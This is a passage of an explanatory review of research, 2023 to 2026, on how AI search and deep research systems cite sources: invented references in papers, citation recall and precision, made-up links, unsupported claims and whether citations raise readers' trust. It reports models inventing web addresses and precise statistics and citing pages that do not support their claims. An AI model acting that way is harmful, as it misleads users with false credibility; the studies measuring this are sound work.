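Some invented references reach the scientific literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that four large archives would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. They counted titles that matched no known work, subtracted the rate from before chatbots were widely used, and assumed that the trend up to August would continue through December. Their estimate is a total, and the method cannot prove that any particular reference is invented. In August 2025, the estimated share of references that were invented ranged from 0.21% on bioRxiv, an archive of biology papers, to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. Most affected papers contained only a few unmatched references among many real ones, which makes them easy to overlook.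 Of the unmatched references in 2,241 bioRxiv papers that later appeared in journals, 85.3% remained in the published versions. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the spread of AI tools that search the web may have contributed.

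## When the model can search: real pages, unsupported claims and readers' trust, 2023 to 2026

Some chatbots could already search the web when Zuccon and colleagues tested ChatGPT. A generative search system searches the web, then has a language model write an answer that cites the pages it found. A deep research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations.

In a typical design, the model writes the number of a retrieved page after a sentence and the software turns that number into a link, so the model cannot invent the address. Other systems let the model write the address itself, which it can get wrong or make up. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (Gienapp, Scells and colleagues, 2024) also describes systems in which the model answers first and the software then looks for pages to support the answer.

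Search helps a model cite real pages more than it helps it cite pages that support its claims. With the farming question about powdery mildew in mungbeans, a working link can fail to support the answer in several ways. The search engine may return a page about mildew on grapevines. If it returns the right page, the model may still misread advice to spray at the first sign of disease as advice to spray before flowering. Or the model may write a spraying rate from memory and cite the mungbean page because the subject matches.

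### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested four early products in February and March 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They put 1,450 questions to each and had 34 people rate the answers and citations. They scored the citations in two ways:

- Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that their citations fully support. Every sentence about the outside world counts, however obvious it is.
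- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany.

Suppose a search engine answers the question about hard-boiled eggs with three sentences and three citations.

| Sentence | Page cited | What the page says |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-boiled eggs keep for a week in the fridge but do not freeze well. | Food-safety agency | They keep for a week |
| (the same sentence) | Cooking site | They do not freeze well |
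| They should go in the fridge within two hours of cooking. | Farm blog | Nothing about cooling eggs |
| Peeled eggs dry out faster. | None | |

Only the first sentence has full support, so recall is 1/3, or 33%. The agency and the cooking site each support half of that sentence. Liu and colleagues count partial support when no single page covers the whole sentence but the pages together do, so both citations pass. The farm blog fails, so precision is 2/3, or 67%. A system could raise its recall by citing dozens of pages for every sentence, but its precision would fall.

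On average, Liu and colleagues found a recall of 51.5% and a precision of 74.5%. Precision is closer to the farming study's measure, by which 11 of 50 real references gave at least partial support. Searching probably accounts for much of the difference, but the questions also differed. Many of Liu and colleagues' questions came from Google users and Reddit, and good web pages are easier to find for those than for specialist questions about grain crops.

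The answers that seemed most useful tended to have the least accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that some engines copied sentences from the pages they cited, which kept the citations accurate but filled the answers with irrelevant material.

### Zuccon's later work on judging answers

Recall and precision cover only part of what makes an answer good. Gienapp and 11 colleagues, including Zuccon, proposed a broader framework with ten qualities in five groups.

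| Group | Qualities |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Logical structure, uniform style |
| Coverage | Breadth, depth |
| Consistency | Agreement with the cited sources, no contradictions within the answer |
| Correctness | Factual accuracy, relevance to the question |
| Clarity | Clear language, clear about the main information and where it comes from |

Gienapp and colleagues treat whether a source supports a statement as a matter of consistency, and whether the statement is true as a matter of correctness. They acknowledge that facts are hard to check and that evaluators often check only whether a reliable source backs the statement.

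They also propose a way to combine judgments of individual statements into a score. It assumes that people read from the top, pay less attention as they go and stop once they have what they need. Each statement's value is therefore multiplied by the chance that a reader gets that far:

score = value of statement 1 × chance of reading it + value of statement 2 × chance of reading it + …

Suppose an answer has three statements, which readers reach 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, and a supported statement is worth 1 and an unsupported one 0. The answer scores 1.8 (1 + 0.8) if only the last statement lacks support, but 1.3 (0.8 + 0.5) if only the first does. Citation recall would be 67% in both cases. Gienapp and colleagues did not test any systems with their framework, and they note that choosing the right weights will take experiments with real readers.

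### Links that never existed

Search has not eliminated invented sources. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked about 23,000 links that ten systems had cited in answers to 100 research questions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made the systems, which date from 2024 and 2025.

Rao and colleagues' software tried to open each link. If that failed, it looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had existed but had gone offline. If there was no copy, the researchers concluded that the page had probably never existed. By this test, the systems invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links.

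| System | Links | Dead but archived | Dead and never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent | 11,309 | 5.2% | 13.3% |

None of the dead links from GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models had archived copies. Search engines normally return a few pages that have since gone offline, so this suggests that the models wrote some addresses from memory. Rao and colleagues could not confirm this without seeing the products' inner workings. They also conclude that deep research agents invent a larger share of their links than simpler search systems do, 10.7% against 4.8%. But they tested only two agents, and Google's supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the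 eight simpler systems did.

The test can overcount or undercount invented links. The Wayback Machine is incomplete, so a real page that it never saved counts as invented. This error makes the rates too high, although Rao and colleagues call them conservative. They also did not count a link as dead if the website blocked automated visitors, as many academic publishers do, which can make the rates too low. They later tried 383 such links from another set of questions in an automated browser. Nearly all led to working websites, but 84% were still blocked, so some of the pages may never have existed.

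Software can at least check links easily. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that ran a similar test, so that the models could replace bad links before finishing an answer. On 435 questions written by experts, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These figures include only links that the tool could confirm as dead. It could not classify 10 to 20% of links. In a sample of such links from answers written without the tool, the researchers found that 11% were dead. At that rate, unclassified links would add one or two percentage points to the figures. The paper also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, which is compatible with the 0.6% only if the larger figure includes links that the model proposed and then dropped. The improvement is still large, but it depends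 on the model. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work.

### Working links and unsupported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) also measured support. All six authors work at the accounting and consulting firm PwC. They ran 14 models as deep research agents on 130 questions, and a language model judged whether each cited page was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

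| Model | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked, but the cited pages supported only 39 to 77% of claims, with a median of 54%. OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced their newest tested models by late 2026, and the replacements may do better.

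The method probably makes support look worse than it was. When assessing relevance, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, about 800 words. Onweller and colleagues do not say whether the same limit applied when it assessed support. If it did, the judge would have missed any evidence further down. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, whether or not it was meant to cover them. And the judge considered each page separately, so both citations for the first egg sentence would have failed. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand while adjusting it, but do not report how often they agreed with it.

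Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search. As they raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average fall was 42 percentage points, which they report as 42%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

The researchers attribute this to models mixing up facts from different pages as the number of sources grows. That is plausible, but more searching may also produce longer reports with more uncited sentences, which the software assigns to the next citation. The paper does not give the number of citations behind each percentage, and a report based on two searches may contain only a few.

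### Where deep research agents go wrong

University researchers also found weak support. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source deep research agents on 20 questions. They also used a language model as the judge, but it compared each claim with the retrieved documents saved in the agent's logs. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

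In a separate test of AI-Q on 50 questions, Hirsch and colleagues measured a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 64.5%, meaning that most of its citations were good but many claims lacked citations that fully covered them. These figures are not directly comparable with the PwC results, because recall also counts claims that have no citation.

Each of the three agents divides the work into roles, which may run on the same language model or different ones. A searcher finds and summarises pages, a note-taker writes notes from the summaries, and a coordinator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues traced each unsupported sentence back through the logs to find the step where the error began.

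Models that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes. In MS-Agent, 0.9% of the sentences sampled from such summaries contained one. AI-Q's summaries combined several documents, and 62.0% of their sentences contained a mistake. But 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the coordinator. About 31% of all the errors were claims unsupported by the material the responsible model had received. The rest were citation faults, such as leaving out a source.

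TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and 95% of its errors were unsupported claims. Typically, the coordinator invented a precise statistic and cited a page that did not contain it. A model can also write a claim first and add a citation afterwards, which is harder to detect when the page happens to support the claim. Rao and colleagues describe an earlier study by Jonas Wallat and colleagues, in which models wrote up to 57% of cited claims from memory and then cited a page that seemed to match.

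Hirsch and colleagues had people label 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the judge gave the same label 76% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain. They also tried two simple fixes. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% when they told the coordinator not to use information without a citation, and to 69.7% when they gave it excerpts from the pages instead of another model's notes. With standard errors of three to four points, these gains could be chance.

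### Whether citations make people trust an answer

Zuccon and colleagues worried that people would see credible references and not bother to check them. Later experiments partly support this. People check few citations, and citations make them trust an answer slightly more.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran the largest experiment on links, with 4,927 American adults in spring 2024. Participants all rated Google's AI answers to the same nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. One randomly chosen group saw the answers with links to sources, and another saw the same text without links. The links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale.

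In the group that saw links, Li and Aral replaced one link in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. They conclude that even invalid references increase trust. But they replaced only one link per answer, so the experiment cannot show how people would react if every reference were invented, as most of ChatGPT's were in 2023.

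Two of Google's nine answers contained errors, so the experiment also provides a little evidence about wrong answers. The answer about fighting inflation included policies for fighting deflation and cited an article about deflation, yet the links still raised trust in it. The links had no clear effect on trust in the other faulty answer, about vaccines.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. The citations were either relevant search results or random links taken from other people's questions. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

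Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with relevant ones, and about 0.13 higher than answers with none. Ding and colleagues write that citations increased trust even when they were random, but they report no direct test of this, and a difference of 0.13 could easily be chance in groups of about 100 people. The gap between random and relevant citations is also hard to explain. Both kinds appeared as plain numbers, and people could see a citation's address only by moving the mouse over its number. They did so for 9.8% of the answers with citations, so most people could not have known which kind they had. The gap may reflect differences between the people in the two groups.

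People who saw citations checked few answers, though 42% of them checked at least one. Moving the mouse over a number was also a very light check, since it showed only the page's address. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a more recent user study of several chatbots, also found low rates. ChatGPT's users checked the most, moving the mouse over references about 22% of the time and clicking on them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction remained high even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

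People may check more when they need the answer for something important. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), several of them researchers at Meta, surveyed 1,000 American users of AI, and most said that they verify answers at least some of the time. The researchers also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw correct or incorrect answers with different signs of reliability, including sources. The signs had a small effect on people's opinions of the chatbot. This effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, but outside an experiment they often never find out.

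Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who checked the sources were better at telling when they could rely on an answer, though they still accepted some wrong answers.
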